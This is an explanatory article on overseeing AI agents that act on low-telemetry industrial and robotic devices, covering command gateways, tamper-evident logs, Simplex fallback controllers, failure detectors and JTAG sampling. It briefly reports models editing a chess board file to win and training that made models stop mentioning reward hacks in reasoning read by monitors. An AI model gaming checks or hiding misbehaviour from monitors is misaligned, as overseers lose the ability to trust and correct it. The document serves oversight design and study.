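# Overseeing AI agents that act through devices with little telemetry

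## How an AI agent acts through a device, and where sight of it is lost

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools. Most agents work on files, websites and databases, where ordinary software can log nearly every step. By 2026 some also wrote software for circuit boards, loaded it onto the chips, and sent commands to industrial and robotic equipment. Much of that equipment sends back very little data about itself, so the people overseeing an agent can usually read which commands it sent but often find it harder to establish what the equipment then did.

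Most of these machines contain an embedded system, which is a computer built into a device to control it, usually with little memory and no screen. The software it stores and runs is called firmware, and engineers "flash" a device when they write new firmware into its memory. Telemetry is the data a device sends out about its state and actions. A pump controller may send out a single number or nothing, while a web server can produce thousands of log lines a minute.

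Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment or power supply. The 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the working parts of OT, chief among them the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, the set point, and sends a signal to an actuator, such as a valve or motor, which changes the process. In a closed loop the result feeds back into the next decision, while in an open loop fixed settings determine the output regardless of the result. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators in a repeating cycle. Small installations that use a PLC as their main controller generally have no central server or operator screen,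 and people play little part in the loop.

Cheap connected devices can be even harder to monitor. In a 2019 report on their risks, NIST contrasted them with ordinary computers, whose administrators can access the firmware, operating system and applications and check the machine's state at any time. Many connected devices are "black boxes" that offer little or no view of their state. Some keep no log of security events, or keep one the owner cannot open.

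### One command, from the model to the water

In an invented example, an agent sets the speed of a pump that fills a tank. The tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, and the pump delivers up to 0.01 cubic metres of water a second. At full speed, with nothing draining out, the level rises by 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005 metres a second. The agent runs the pump at full speed until the water reaches its normal height, 0.5 metres below the rim, then sends a stop command. If the pump keeps running at that speed, the tank overflows 0.5 ÷ 0.005 = 100 seconds later.

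The command begins as model output. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of how developers build agents, describes a loop in which the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant information from its memory, and proposes an action. Software then checks the proposal, a tool carries it out, and the outcome updates the environment and the agent's memory. Xu reports a growing practice of logging the whole trajectory of prompts, tool calls, tool outputs and outcomes. Such a log preserves the text around a decision but not the computation inside the model that led to it.

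The model acts by issuing a tool call, which many agents do through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call contains the tool's name and its arguments, for example the name of a tool for setting pump speed and the value zero. The reply contains some content and an error flag. The program on the tool's side writes that reply, so a reply without an error shows only that the program registered no fault, not what the pump did. A tool can also declare the format of its results, which lets the receiving software detect malformed results, but this check doesn't detect false results in the correct format.

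How much of this exchange is recorded depends on developers' choices. The standard recommends logging tool use for audit and letting a person refuse a call, but requires neither. Model Context Protocol is also phasing out its own log messages and directing developers to other channels, including OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software. According to the monitoring vendor OpenObserve, OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI leave out the text of prompts and responses by default because it often contains personal data.

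A gateway, software that every command must pass through, may sit between the agent and the device. It can record who sent each command and when. It usually also translates general instructions, such as "stop", into messages in the device's protocol. A log on the agent's side of the gateway contains the general instruction, but the message actually sent to the device appears only in a log on the device's side.

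The message then crosses a network, where records are often sparse. Dragos, a US company that sells monitoring for OT networks, says in its announcement *Launched* (2026) that 46 percent of its site assessments found adequate network monitoring. The company adds that the critical data disappears once the commands have gone out, so nobody can retrieve it afterwards. NIST observed in 2019 that ordinary security products often cannot interpret the protocols that connected devices use, and that some devices communicate with each other directly by radio, outside any monitored network.

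Finally, the message reaches the device's firmware. According to NIST, control loops take from milliseconds to minutes to complete a cycle, while a control centre may poll its field devices every 5 seconds or every 60. A loop with a 10-millisecond cycle runs 6,000 times between two readings a minute apart. The historian, a database of past process readings, stores those two readings, but what the firmware did between them is not recorded unless someone has arranged to record it.

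Polling the tank every 5 seconds gives twenty readings before it overflows, with the water 25 millimetres higher each time. Polling every 60 seconds gives one or two, and the first may arrive after the water has risen 300 of the 500 spare millimetres. Both calculations assume that each reading measures the water level, but the controller may well return the speed that the agent last set instead.

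The last steps, from the controller's electrical signal to the motor and from the motor to the water, happen outside any computer. Only a sensor that someone chose to install can record them, and its measurements always have some uncertainty.

### When two states look alike

Observability is how well a person or program can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Suppose the pump controller reports only the last speed command it received. A report of zero could mean that the pump has stopped, or that a relay has stuck and the pump is still running at full speed.

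A monitor that receives only the device's output cannot distinguish these two states, whether it is a simple threshold, a trained model or an engineer with thirty years' experience. If h is the rule that turns the device's internal state into its output, then h(A) = h(B) = 0. The monitor's verdict is some function g of that output, so g(h(A)) = g(h(B)), and it raises the alarm in both states or in neither. The output also doesn't change the probability of either state. If an engineer believed beforehand that the relay sticks once in every thousand stops, one in a thousand is still the right estimate after the zero arrives, because the device outputs zero in both states.

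Control theory extends the idea over time by calling two starting states indistinguishable if every sequence of inputs produces the same sequence of outputs from both. An overseer can sometimes tell apart two states that look the same by sending a test input to which they respond differently. That fails here because the controller would echo any new speed in either state. The overseer therefore needs an additional output that differs between the states, such as a level gauge reading. Ten seconds after the stop command, the water in state B is 50 millimetres higher than in state A.

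How far an operator can trust the gauge depends on the route its signal takes. A gauge wired directly to its own display is an independent channel, which means a source of evidence that neither the agent nor the monitored software can change. If the signal passes through the pump controller first, the gauge is not independent, because faulty or updated firmware can alter the reading.

Adding outputs to observe a system can also change how it behaves, which engineers call the probe effect. Suppose a developer makes a device send a 60-character status message over a serial cable, a simple wired link, at the common rate of 115,200 bits a second. Each character takes 10 bits, so the message takes about 5 milliseconds. If the firmware waits for the message to finish, a control loop with a 10-millisecond cycle loses about half of that cycle. This delay can make a timing fault appear or disappear.

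An agent faces the same limits as the people who watch it. In Xu's notation, an action changes the environment from E(t) to E(t+1), and the agent receives Obs(E(t+1)), an observation that may leave out most of the environment. Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, described a research agent, trained on 14 days of network traffic, that reads six packet counts and then decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. If an intrusion and a harmless fault produce the same six counts, the agent cannot use the counts to tell them apart.

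### Where the agent sits

In the tank example, an agent runs on a server and commands a device whose firmware somebody else wrote. This is the easiest arrangement to oversee. Every command crosses a boundary where people can log or refuse it, and the firmware stays the same, so the device's past behaviour is some guide to what a given command will do.

An agent that writes firmware affects the device indirectly. A log can capture all of its tool calls, which are edits, builds and a flash command, but the device's behaviour comes later, perhaps months after the agent's session has ended. Temboo's *Programming the Physical World with Coding Agents*, an article by a company that is building an agent for embedded software, explains why reading the code is not enough to predict that behaviour. Code that compiles may still misbehave on a particular chip with particular sensors attached, and developers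 begin to find out only after flashing, from serial logs, error traces and odd timing and power use. The agent also writes the code that determines what the device reports, and an innocent mistake there can spoil the readings that people would use to find it.

A model that runs on the device leaves the fewest records. NIST explains that some systems need their computing close to the sensors and actuators because signals take too long to travel elsewhere and back. In this design, however, no tool call crosses a gateway. The model's inputs and outputs pass through the device's own small memory, and they survive only if a designer set aside storage for them or bandwidth to send them out. A rule such as "log every action of the agent" therefore provides a good deal of oversight for an agent on a server but rather little for a model inside a pump.

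Agents already command devices and replace their software in everyday engineering. *AI Agents Can Run Real Test Hardware Now* (Celep, 2026) describes the test lab of Linutronix, an embedded-Linux company. In the lab, an off-the-shelf agent reserves a circuit board, flashes it, follows its boot messages on the serial console and runs a test. If a bad flash leaves the board dead, the agent turns the power off and on again. The agent does this work daily on real boards, with no human in the loop. In Celep's example, a developer asks for a new test, and the first run fails because the kernel, the core of the operating system, hangs during start-up. The agent corrects the timing, flashes the board again and repeats the test.

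Celep credits the lab rather than the agent. A small computer beside the board controls its power, console and boot media, and it keeps working when the board's operating system crashes. The agent connects through an MCP server and has the same operations as a human user: reserve, power, flash, console, run and release. The network blocks connections to any board the agent has not reserved, and reservations expire automatically. The agent holds no permanent credentials. According to Celep, it can damage at most one board.

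Linutronix sells such labs, and Celep gives no count of runs, failures or ruined boards. Mistakes are also easier to undo in a test lab. Xu distinguishes actions by how easily people can reverse them, and on a test bench a power cycle or a fresh flash reverses most things, but neither would reverse a tank overflow. The serial console carries whatever the software on the board prints, and the agent has just installed that software, so the console is not an independent channel.

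### Industrial adoption and the cost of poor visibility

Industry is moving in the same direction, though how far is unclear. Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that companies were moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Early adopters were deploying AI applications and controllers, and some were exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. Lee names no site and doesn't say whether "exploring" means pilot projects or only plans. Lack of skill is unlikely to be the obstacle. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that agents had moved physical equipment on industrial systems new to them, in an isolated laboratory at the consultancy Booz Allen.

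Lee worries about how investigators will work out what happened after something goes wrong. To tell a cyberattack from a malfunction or an operator's error, they need data collected inside the OT network at the time. Many organisations have none, either because their monitoring covers only office computers or because they never paid for any. AI adds its own decisions to the possible causes, and pressure from boards and investors to adopt it quickly leaves less time for testing. Lee wants companies to install OT monitoring before they add AI, to hold AI to the testing standards that control systems already meet, and to keep the ability to run the plant without it.

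Agents can improve the record on their own side of the gateway. A technician who turns a dial leaves no log, whereas an agent has to make its request through a structured call, and Xu counts stronger auditing among the benefits of such calls. But Lee's point concerns the network and equipment beyond the gateway, which these logs don't cover. If the tank overflows, a perfect log of tool calls will show a stop command and a reply without errors, but investigators still won't know whether the message got lost, the firmware didn't act on it or the relay stuck.

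The best-known figure in favour of monitoring comes from Lee's own company. In a February press release, Dragos (2026) reported that organisations with comprehensive visibility of their OT detected and contained ransomware in an average of 5 days, against 42 days across the industry. Dragos sells that visibility, and the comparison has other weaknesses. The same release also gives 42 days as the average "dwell time" of ransomware, which usually means the time an intruder stays undiscovered. If so, the 5-day figure includes containment and the 42-day figure does not. Companies that pay for thorough monitoring probably also have more staff and better-rehearsed plans, which would explain some of the difference. Ransomware is also a different problem from an agent that sets the wrong pump speed. The figures make it plausible that visibility shortens an investigation, but they don't measure how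 much time it would save with agents.

In 30 percent of the incidents that Dragos responded to, the first sign was an operational problem that the owners could not explain, and 82 percent of organisations had no clear criteria for when such a problem should lead to a cyber investigation. The 30 percent figure calls for some caution, because the web page for Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) gives it as the share of OT networks that have visibility.

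A survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, supports the same conclusion, though its summary also comes from a page that Dragos (2025) hosts. Ten percent of respondents reported full visibility at the supervisory control level, which includes operators' screens and control servers. Forty-nine percent had detection tools made for OT, and coverage dropped sharply at lower levels, which include the controllers, sensors and actuators.

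## Logging and limiting commands before they reach the device

A gateway between the agent and the device is the last place where software outside the device can block a command. Engineers can usually add a gateway without changing the device, which helps when the device is, for example, an old pump controller that keeps no log.

### One request through a gateway

To start filling the tank, the agent from the tank example sends a typed request, in which each named field accepts one kind of value. Here the device is "pump 1", the action is "set speed", the value is 100 and the unit is percent. The gateway first checks the form, and would reject the speed "fast" because that field accepts only numbers. Next it checks that the pump is on its list of devices and that this agent may control it. Then it compares the request with fixed limits, such as a range of 0 to 100 percent and at most one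 change every two seconds. Stop commands are exempt from the two-second limit because they should never be delayed. If the request passes every check, the gateway translates it into the pump's protocol and sends it. Otherwise it returns a refusal and the reason.

Either way, the gateway records the time, the agent's identity, the request, the rule that decided the outcome, the translated message and any reply. Refusals are worth logging too, because an agent that asks for 120 percent forty times in an hour has probably misunderstood its task, and the pump's behaviour would not reveal that.

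Agentic HIL, an open-source package that reached version 0.28.0 in November 2026, is a working gateway of this kind for circuit boards. It lets a coding agent flash a board, read its serial port and exchange messages over a CAN bus, the shared wiring that links controllers in cars and machines. The operator declares which devices exist, and the software refuses a request for any other device before opening its driver. Permitted actions run with a time limit and return a structured result containing a success flag, an error type, likely causes and the location of the log. The same checks apply to the agent, automated tests and people using the command line. According to the project's documentation, Agentic HIL puts the checks in the gateway because an agent program's permission system evaluates only shell text and differs from product to product, while a gateway can evaluate the hardware action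 itself.

The package also uses a hash chain to make later changes to its log detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any data into a short number that changes completely if the data changes at all. In the chain, each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash: h(i) = H(record i, h(i−1)). If someone edits record 40 of 100, the stored hashes no longer match from record 40 onwards. An auditor who keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere can detect even a rewrite of the whole chain. When Agentic HIL finds its chain broken, it keeps the test bench out of use until an operator intervenes, since running another test can't restore lost evidence. However, a hash chain only protects records after the software has written them, so it can't detect a false reply from a device.

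The identity field may be unreliable. Agentic HIL can share one bench among the computers on a network, but this mode has no authentication, and the documentation advises using it only on a trusted network. Any computer on that network can submit a job, so the log alone can't prove who submitted it. An organisation that runs several agents needs separate credentials for each, or its investigators will know that an agent stopped the pump but not which one.

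### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

A speed limit in a file that the agent can edit works only if the agent doesn't change it. Coding agents routinely edit files, and one told to increase the flow could easily mistake the limit for a bug.

There is experimental evidence for this worry, though it comes from chess. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Palisade told models to win a match against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs and never won normally, while the earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36 percent of 123 runs. Both models are old, and an unbeatable opponent creates an unusually strong incentive to cheat. But the models could use their tools to edit the file that determined success, and an agent could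 do the same to a pump limit stored in its project folder.

Writing the limit into the agent's instructions is weaker still, because the model has to interpret the rule and choose to follow it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which the most cautious agent rejected only 10 percent of hazardous tasks. Newer models may do better, but an operator still can't inspect a model's inclination to refuse the way they can inspect a number in a configuration file.

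GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of its agent workflows, assumes that an agent will try to write data it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it legitimately has. GitHub's software therefore logs everything and holds back all of an agent's changes for checking. Agentic HIL applies a similar principle to hardware. Its configuration and audit record sit outside the agent's working folder, where the agent's file tools can't reach them. The agent can give up permissions through its own tools, but only the operator can grant more, from a separate command line. The package also blocks flashing a board while the configuration allows raw debugger commands or a full erase of the chip.

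A separate folder is a fairly modest barrier by itself. Running the gateway under another user account or on another machine is stronger, because the operating system or the network then enforces the separation. The operator also has to read the limits, because a newly generated Agentic HIL configuration grants every permission that has a corresponding tool, except the two broad ones. Its defaults are therefore a poor guide to what a particular board can safely do.

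### A governance layer, tested in simulation

Fixed ranges don't adjust to circumstances. A robot arm can safely move at full speed in an empty cell but should slow down when a person walks in. Qin and colleagues propose a "runtime governance layer" for embodied agents, meaning agents that act through robots or other physical machines. The layer takes the surroundings into account and keeps monitoring after a command is sent.

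In this design, the agent can only request "capability packages". Each package wraps one skill, such as grasping an object, and declares the conditions it needs, the permissions it requires, its risk level and how to undo it. An admission check first determines whether the current environment permits the package. A policy guard then checks the parameters against the rules and allows, modifies or denies the request, or escalates it to a person. In a space shared with people, for example, it might reduce the force and speed of a grasp. While the skill runs, a watcher compares telemetry with the rules. If it detects a violation, a recovery manager can retry, return to a safe state or hand control to a human. Every stage writes to an audit record, which also helps meet the legal logging requirements that apply to some of these systems.

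Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated robot arm on a moving base, with six skills and four environments. They ran 1,000 randomised trials for each method and task. Half of the trials contained an unauthorised request, and in the other half the simulator injected a problem during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The comparison included their own versions of two published filters, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check a plan only before execution.

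| Method | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Violations after which unsafe action continued | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Static rules | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks built into each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
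| Governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The blocking results are the most useful for someone designing a gateway. Static rules missed violations that depended on context, such as entry into a forbidden zone, and the three methods that used context all blocked the same number. Of 1,000 requests, the layer blocked 490 of the 507 unauthorised ones and none of the 493 legitimate ones. Qin and colleagues expect some false refusals in practice, because allowed and forbidden requests were unusually easy to tell apart in the simulation.

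They also prove that no request can bypass the layer. The proof assumes that the layer is the only route to the machine, which an engineer has to ensure with wiring and network rules. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the layer's rules are right. The 17 unauthorised requests that got through had passed all the checks, typically because the agent invoked a registered skill outside its permitted environment.

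The 61.3 percent for detection during execution is much weaker evidence, because the watcher did not analyse any real signal. The simulator counted a violation as detected with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment. Those four numbers average 0.6, so the result roughly matches the preset values. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the possible circularity and vary the setting from 0 to 1, which raises detection from 0 to 96.4 percent. This shows how the rest of the system responds to a better or worse watcher, but not how well a real one would perform. Detection also cannot explain the whole fall in unsafe action, because unsafe action continued after only 79.6 percent of violations even when the setting was 0 and the watcher detected nothing.

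The layer detected only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close, because three of the four environment profiles ignored people by design. An operator who selected the wrong profile would turn off this protection without getting an error message.

The checks took less than a microsecond, but on a real robot, passing messages between programs would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. That delay could take up to 5 percent of a 10-millisecond control cycle, or up to half of a 1-millisecond cycle. For the fastest control loops, Qin and colleagues recommend putting safety mechanisms inside the controller or in hardware.

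They also consider what should happen if the layer crashes, and choose to stop all actions by default. This is safe only for a machine that stops when it no longer receives commands. With the tank, if the gateway crashes while the pump is running and then passes no commands, it also blocks the stop command, so the pump could keep running.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), handles this case by keeping a second controller ready. In normal operation, a complex controller runs the machine. It may perform very well, but nobody can fully verify it. The second controller is much simpler, and engineers have established that it keeps the machine safe. A decision module monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller when the state approaches a safety boundary.

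The boundary has to lie some way inside S, the set of all safe states, because switching at the edge of S would leave the simple controller too little time to keep the machine safe. Let R be the smaller set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the machine inside S. The module leaves the complex controller in charge only if the state will still be in R at the next check.

For the tank, the simple controller only has to switch off the pump. Suppose the controller reads a level gauge every second, the pump takes 3 seconds to stop, and the gauge can be wrong by 10 millimetres. The water rises 5 millimetres a second, so it can rise 4 × 5 = 20 millimetres before the flow stops. Adding the gauge error, the controller must act when the reading is 30 millimetres below the rim. With one reading a minute, that distance becomes 63 × 5 + 10 = 325 millimetres, almost two thirds of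 the 500 millimetres that are normally free.

This calculation is useful for overseeing AI because it doesn't involve the agent, so an engineer can defend it without knowing how the model works or what goals it might have. But the simple controller needs its own way to cut off the pump. In the example from the previous section, a relay has stuck, and sending a second stop command through the same relay wouldn't stop the pump.

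Simplex also requires someone to work out R. That took a few lines for the tank, but it can be a hard research problem for a walking robot, and some processes have no state to which a simple controller could safely return them. The boundary also covers only the dangers its designers thought of, so an agent that fills the tank from the wrong source would stay inside it.

Qin and colleagues count Simplex among the predecessors of their layer. In their comparison, Simplex offers recovery and monitoring during execution, but no interface for human override and no audit record. An operator who wants to know why the simple controller took over has to add logging.

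Engineers now use the term runtime assurance for designs in which a trusted component supervises a less trusted one while it runs. NVIDIA's *HIL Architecture* describes a recent related design, Halos Outside-In Safety. The perception software, monitors and a "Safety Core" run on a separate computer, which receives camera streams and returns a safety decision. For testing, a second computer simulates the scene and supplies the images. The separation resembles the one in Simplex, but recognising a person in a camera image takes complex software, which an engineer can't verify as easily as a level gauge and a switch.

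### Robots that output motor commands

All these checks are easier when an agent requests a named action or setting, such as a grasp or a pump speed. Many newer robots, however, use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output movements directly. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses three such models in its experiments. Each outputs seven numbers per step, which describe the gripper's position and orientation and how far it is open. One of the models, π0, predicts 50 steps at a time and carries out five before predicting again, while another, OpenVLA, predicts and carries out one step at a time.

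A model that outputs seven numbers per step, at ten steps a second, produces 252,000 numbers an hour. Storing them is easy, but no entry records an action such as "picked up the cup", and a reviewer can't tell from a row of coordinates whether the robot was reaching for the cup or for the kettle behind it. Qin and colleagues concede that their capability packages don't suit these models. Limits would have to apply to the movements themselves, for example by capping the gripper's speed or restricting the space it may enter.

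unilabsim's *Hardware Safety Layers* lists what such limits involve, in software between the model and the motor driver. It rejects malformed values, keeps each joint target within the joint's range, restricts the change from one step to the next and then limits the overall rate of movement. Suppose a joint is at 0.50 radians and the model asks for 3.00. If the operator has set a maximum of 2.00 and a largest step of 0.05, the motor receives 0.55. A useful log keeps both the 3.00 and the 0.55. With only the second number, a reviewer would see a smooth movement and never learn that the model had asked for an impossible one.

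The list also includes a watchdog, a timer that makes the robot hold its last safe target or enter a safe state if no fresh command arrives. Holding still is often sensible for an arm, but a pump that kept running at its last speed would overflow the tank, so its watchdog has to switch it off.

Limits of this sort prevent violent movements, but a robot can stay within them and still place the cup on the wrong shelf. Researchers have therefore built failure detectors for VLA models. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on an earlier detector, *SAFE* (2025), which adds a small program called a probe. The probe reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while producing an action, and turns them into a failure score at every step. The probe needs access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model from a vendor may not have.

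The score then needs a threshold. *FailureSpot*, *SAFECAST* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) all use functional conformal prediction, which sets a threshold that varies over the course of a task. In simplified form, the researchers take 99 successful runs, record the furthest each run's score rose above the usual curve, rank these values from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 95th. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This 5% is α, the false-alarm rate that the operator chooses. A larger α lowers the threshold, which causes more false alarms but also lets the detector react to weaker signs of failure.

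The guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, so researchers have to measure separately what share of failures the detector catches. Five percent is also a lot in a busy workplace, where a robot that completes 1,000 tasks a day could produce about 50 false alarms.

The guarantee also holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that scores on successful runs stayed similar on new tasks, so the thresholds seemed to carry over. Replacing the model can be much more disruptive. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, which studied software agents rather than robots, Dubey (2026) moved a monitor from one language model to another without recalibrating it. The monitor then raised alarms on 75 percent of healthy runs and distinguished good runs from bad ones no better than chance. It worked well again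 after recalibration on the new model. An operator who updates the model behind a robot should assume that the old alarm threshold is no longer valid.

Identifying what has gone wrong is harder still. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) measured how often a probe named the right type of failure at its first alarm. On real robots, with five failure types, guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Three versions of the probe were right 54 to 57 percent of the time on tasks seen in training, but only 13 to 22 percent on new tasks. In further tests with seven failure types, where guessing would be right 14 percent of the time, they were right 25 to 40 percent of the time under familiar conditions and 17 to 30 percent under unfamiliar ones. On an unfamiliar task, an alarm from such a probe is a reason to stop the robot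 and look, but its diagnosis is of little use.

### What a command log cannot show

A log of typed requests is much easier to analyse than a stream of motor commands, and Dubey's experiments indicate what automated checks can detect in one. They cover 2,823 runs by software agents, most built on small open models and some on Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the best models of late 2026. A statistical monitor that used each step's output, tool calls and timing caught 54 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 17 percent of healthy runs. At those rates, if one run in twenty failed, 1,000 runs would produce about 27 correct alarms and 162 false ones.

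A simpler method did better on the same runs. It used the tool results the agent had received to recompute the total the agent had stated, and caught 60 percent of failures. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised this to 96 percent. Neither check raised a false alarm on any of 63 healthy runs. This is encouraging for operators, because such checks need no training and anyone can follow how they work.

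However, they compare the agent's statements with the tool results, and have to assume those results are correct. Dubey also tested a check on the format of tool results, which caught 46 percent of the cases in which the experiment had corrupted the information given to the agent. Dubey concluded that detecting a wrong but plausible value requires an outside reference.

In the tank example, the gateway's log of a stop command would be the same whether or not the pump stopped. Suppose the log for 14:02:10 contains the agent's request to set the pump speed to 0, a note that the request met all limits, the message sent to the pump controller, and the controller's reply of no error and speed 0. The agent then reports that it has stopped the pump. It made the required call, the reply has the correct format, and the agent's report agrees with the tool result. But if the relay has stuck, the pump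 keeps running and the tank overflows 100 seconds later, at 14:03:50.

The log records the requested pump speed but not the water level. An investigator could calculate the level from the speeds and times, at 5 millimetres for each second at full speed, only by assuming that the pump ran as commanded, which is itself in question. The calculation also assumes that nobody drew water from the tank or started the pump from a local panel, since the gateway only logs commands that pass through it.

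For an agent that writes firmware, the log ends with the hash of the file it flashed and the flashing tool's report of success.

The log still helps narrow down causes. If it contains no stop command, the fault lies with the agent or its connection to the gateway, and the investigator doesn't need to dismantle the pump. If it contains a stop command that the gateway refused, the limits need correcting. The investigator has to look beyond the log only when the command went out and the reply looks normal.

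### Why the agent's written reasoning does not fill the gap

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can store this text alongside the commands. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, cites earlier work in which monitors that read the reasoning detected reward hacking, where a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. The paper argues that the text can be useful without faithfully describing the model's computation, as long as readers can use it to predict what matters, such as whether an action will cause harm.

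However, training can damage that usefulness. Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training acts on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that pointed to hacking became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

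The run did not contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the training pressure on the text caused the change. An operator who buys access to a model usually can't check whether its developer trained it this way. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have reported an improvement while the hacking got worse.

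For the tank, even perfectly candid reasoning would not help, because the agent learns about the pump from the same reply that appears in the log. The controller returned a speed of 0, so the agent would sincerely write that the pump had stopped, and the overseer would learn nothing more about the relay or the water.

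## Reading a device's state through its debug port

An engineer who doubts the pump controller's reply can read the state of the chip that sent it. Most embedded processors have a debug port, a hardware connection that lets an outside tool read or control the processor. Developers use the port to find faults in new firmware. An overseer can also use it when a device keeps no log, because dedicated circuits in the chip read the state without relying on the firmware to report it.

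### Four wires and a chain of cells

JTAG, the best-known debug port, began as a way to check solder joints. According to *IEEE 1149.1 JTAG and Boundary Scan Tutorial* (Bennetts, Ley and Bales, 2022), manufacturers had tested finished circuit boards since the mid-1970s on a "bed of nails", a fixture whose metal pins touch the board's wiring at many points. By the mid-1980s, components sat closer together and on both sides of the board, and some wiring ran through inner layers, so the pins often couldn't reach the points they needed to touch. In 1985, test engineers from several European electronics companies formed a group to solve the problem. North American companies joined, and it became the Joint Test Action Group, or JTAG. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published the group's design in 1990 as standard 1149.1, which most engineers call JTAG.

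The design replaces the nails with circuits inside the chip. Each signal pin has a boundary-scan cell, a small memory element that normally lets the signal pass through. On command, all the cells capture the values at their pins, each a 0 or a 1, at the same moment. The cells form a chain around the edge of the chip. At each clock tick, every value moves one cell along, so the captured values leave the chip one after another on a single wire. The tool can also shift new values in and make the cells apply them to the output pins.

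The test access port uses four wires and an optional fifth for reset. Test Data In and Test Data Out carry data, and Test Clock sets the timing. The port's controller has 16 states, and the value on the fourth wire, Test Mode Select, determines the next state at each clock tick. One branch of states loads the instruction register, and another captures and shifts data. The instruction determines which data register is connected between the two data wires.

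| Instruction | Data register | Use |
|---|---|---|
| BYPASS | A single bit | Skips this chip to reach others on the same chain |
| IDCODE (optional) | 32 bits | Identifies the chip's manufacturer, part number and version |
| SAMPLE | The boundary cells | Reads the pins while the chip works normally |
| EXTEST | The boundary cells | Drives the output pins and reads the input pins |

The 32-bit number identifies the chip, not its software, so it stays the same when an agent replaces the controller's firmware. SAMPLE is the useful instruction for oversight. Bennetts and colleagues compare it to an electronic camera taking snapshots of a working system. The test circuits have their own clock. Capturing data and shifting it out do not disturb the signals on the pins. But EXTEST would take over the pins that drive the pump.

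Suppose the controller has reported a speed of 0 and the water is still rising. The engineer samples the cell at the pin that drives the relay. A 1 means the chip is still sending the run signal, so the fault is in the controller. A 0 suggests a fault in the relay, the motor or the wiring. The command log couldn't distinguish these cases. However, the cell sits just inside the pin, so a cracked solder joint outside the chip would not affect its value. Some chips also use their JTAG port mainly for debugging and support little or no boundary scan.

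### Pulses that fall between samples

On a chip with 500 boundary cells and a 10-megahertz test clock, each tick lasts 0.1 microseconds, so shifting out all the cells takes at least 500 × 0.1 = 50 microseconds. The controller needs four more ticks to get from the end of one shift to the start of the next. Each sample therefore takes 50.4 microseconds, which allows about 19,800 samples a second, not counting any delay in the equipment attached to the port.

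Sampling can miss a pulse shorter than the interval between samples. If a pin changes from 0 to 1 for 20 microseconds at a random moment, the chance that a sample catches it is 20 ÷ 50.4, or about 40 percent. Otherwise, the samples before and after the pulse both contain a 0. Such a pulse would be harmless for the tank, since a mechanical relay needs milliseconds to move, but an electronic motor driver could respond to it.

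Sampling can also make a regular signal appear to switch far more slowly than it does. Many controllers set a motor's speed by pulse-width modulation (PWM), which switches the power on and off and varies the share of time it is on. At 20,000 pulses a second, one pulse starts every 50 microseconds. If samples are 50.4 microseconds apart, each falls 0.4 microseconds later in the cycle than the last, and on a graph the pin would appear to switch on and off about 160 times a second. Over a long enough period, the share of samples containing a 1 would still give the right power setting.

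A faster clock shortens the sampling time. At 100 megahertz, the same sample would take about 5 microseconds, but all the chips on a chain share one clock, so the slowest chip limits its speed. An instrument attached directly to the pin avoids the long shift, if somebody can reach the pin.

### Halting, stepping and reading memory

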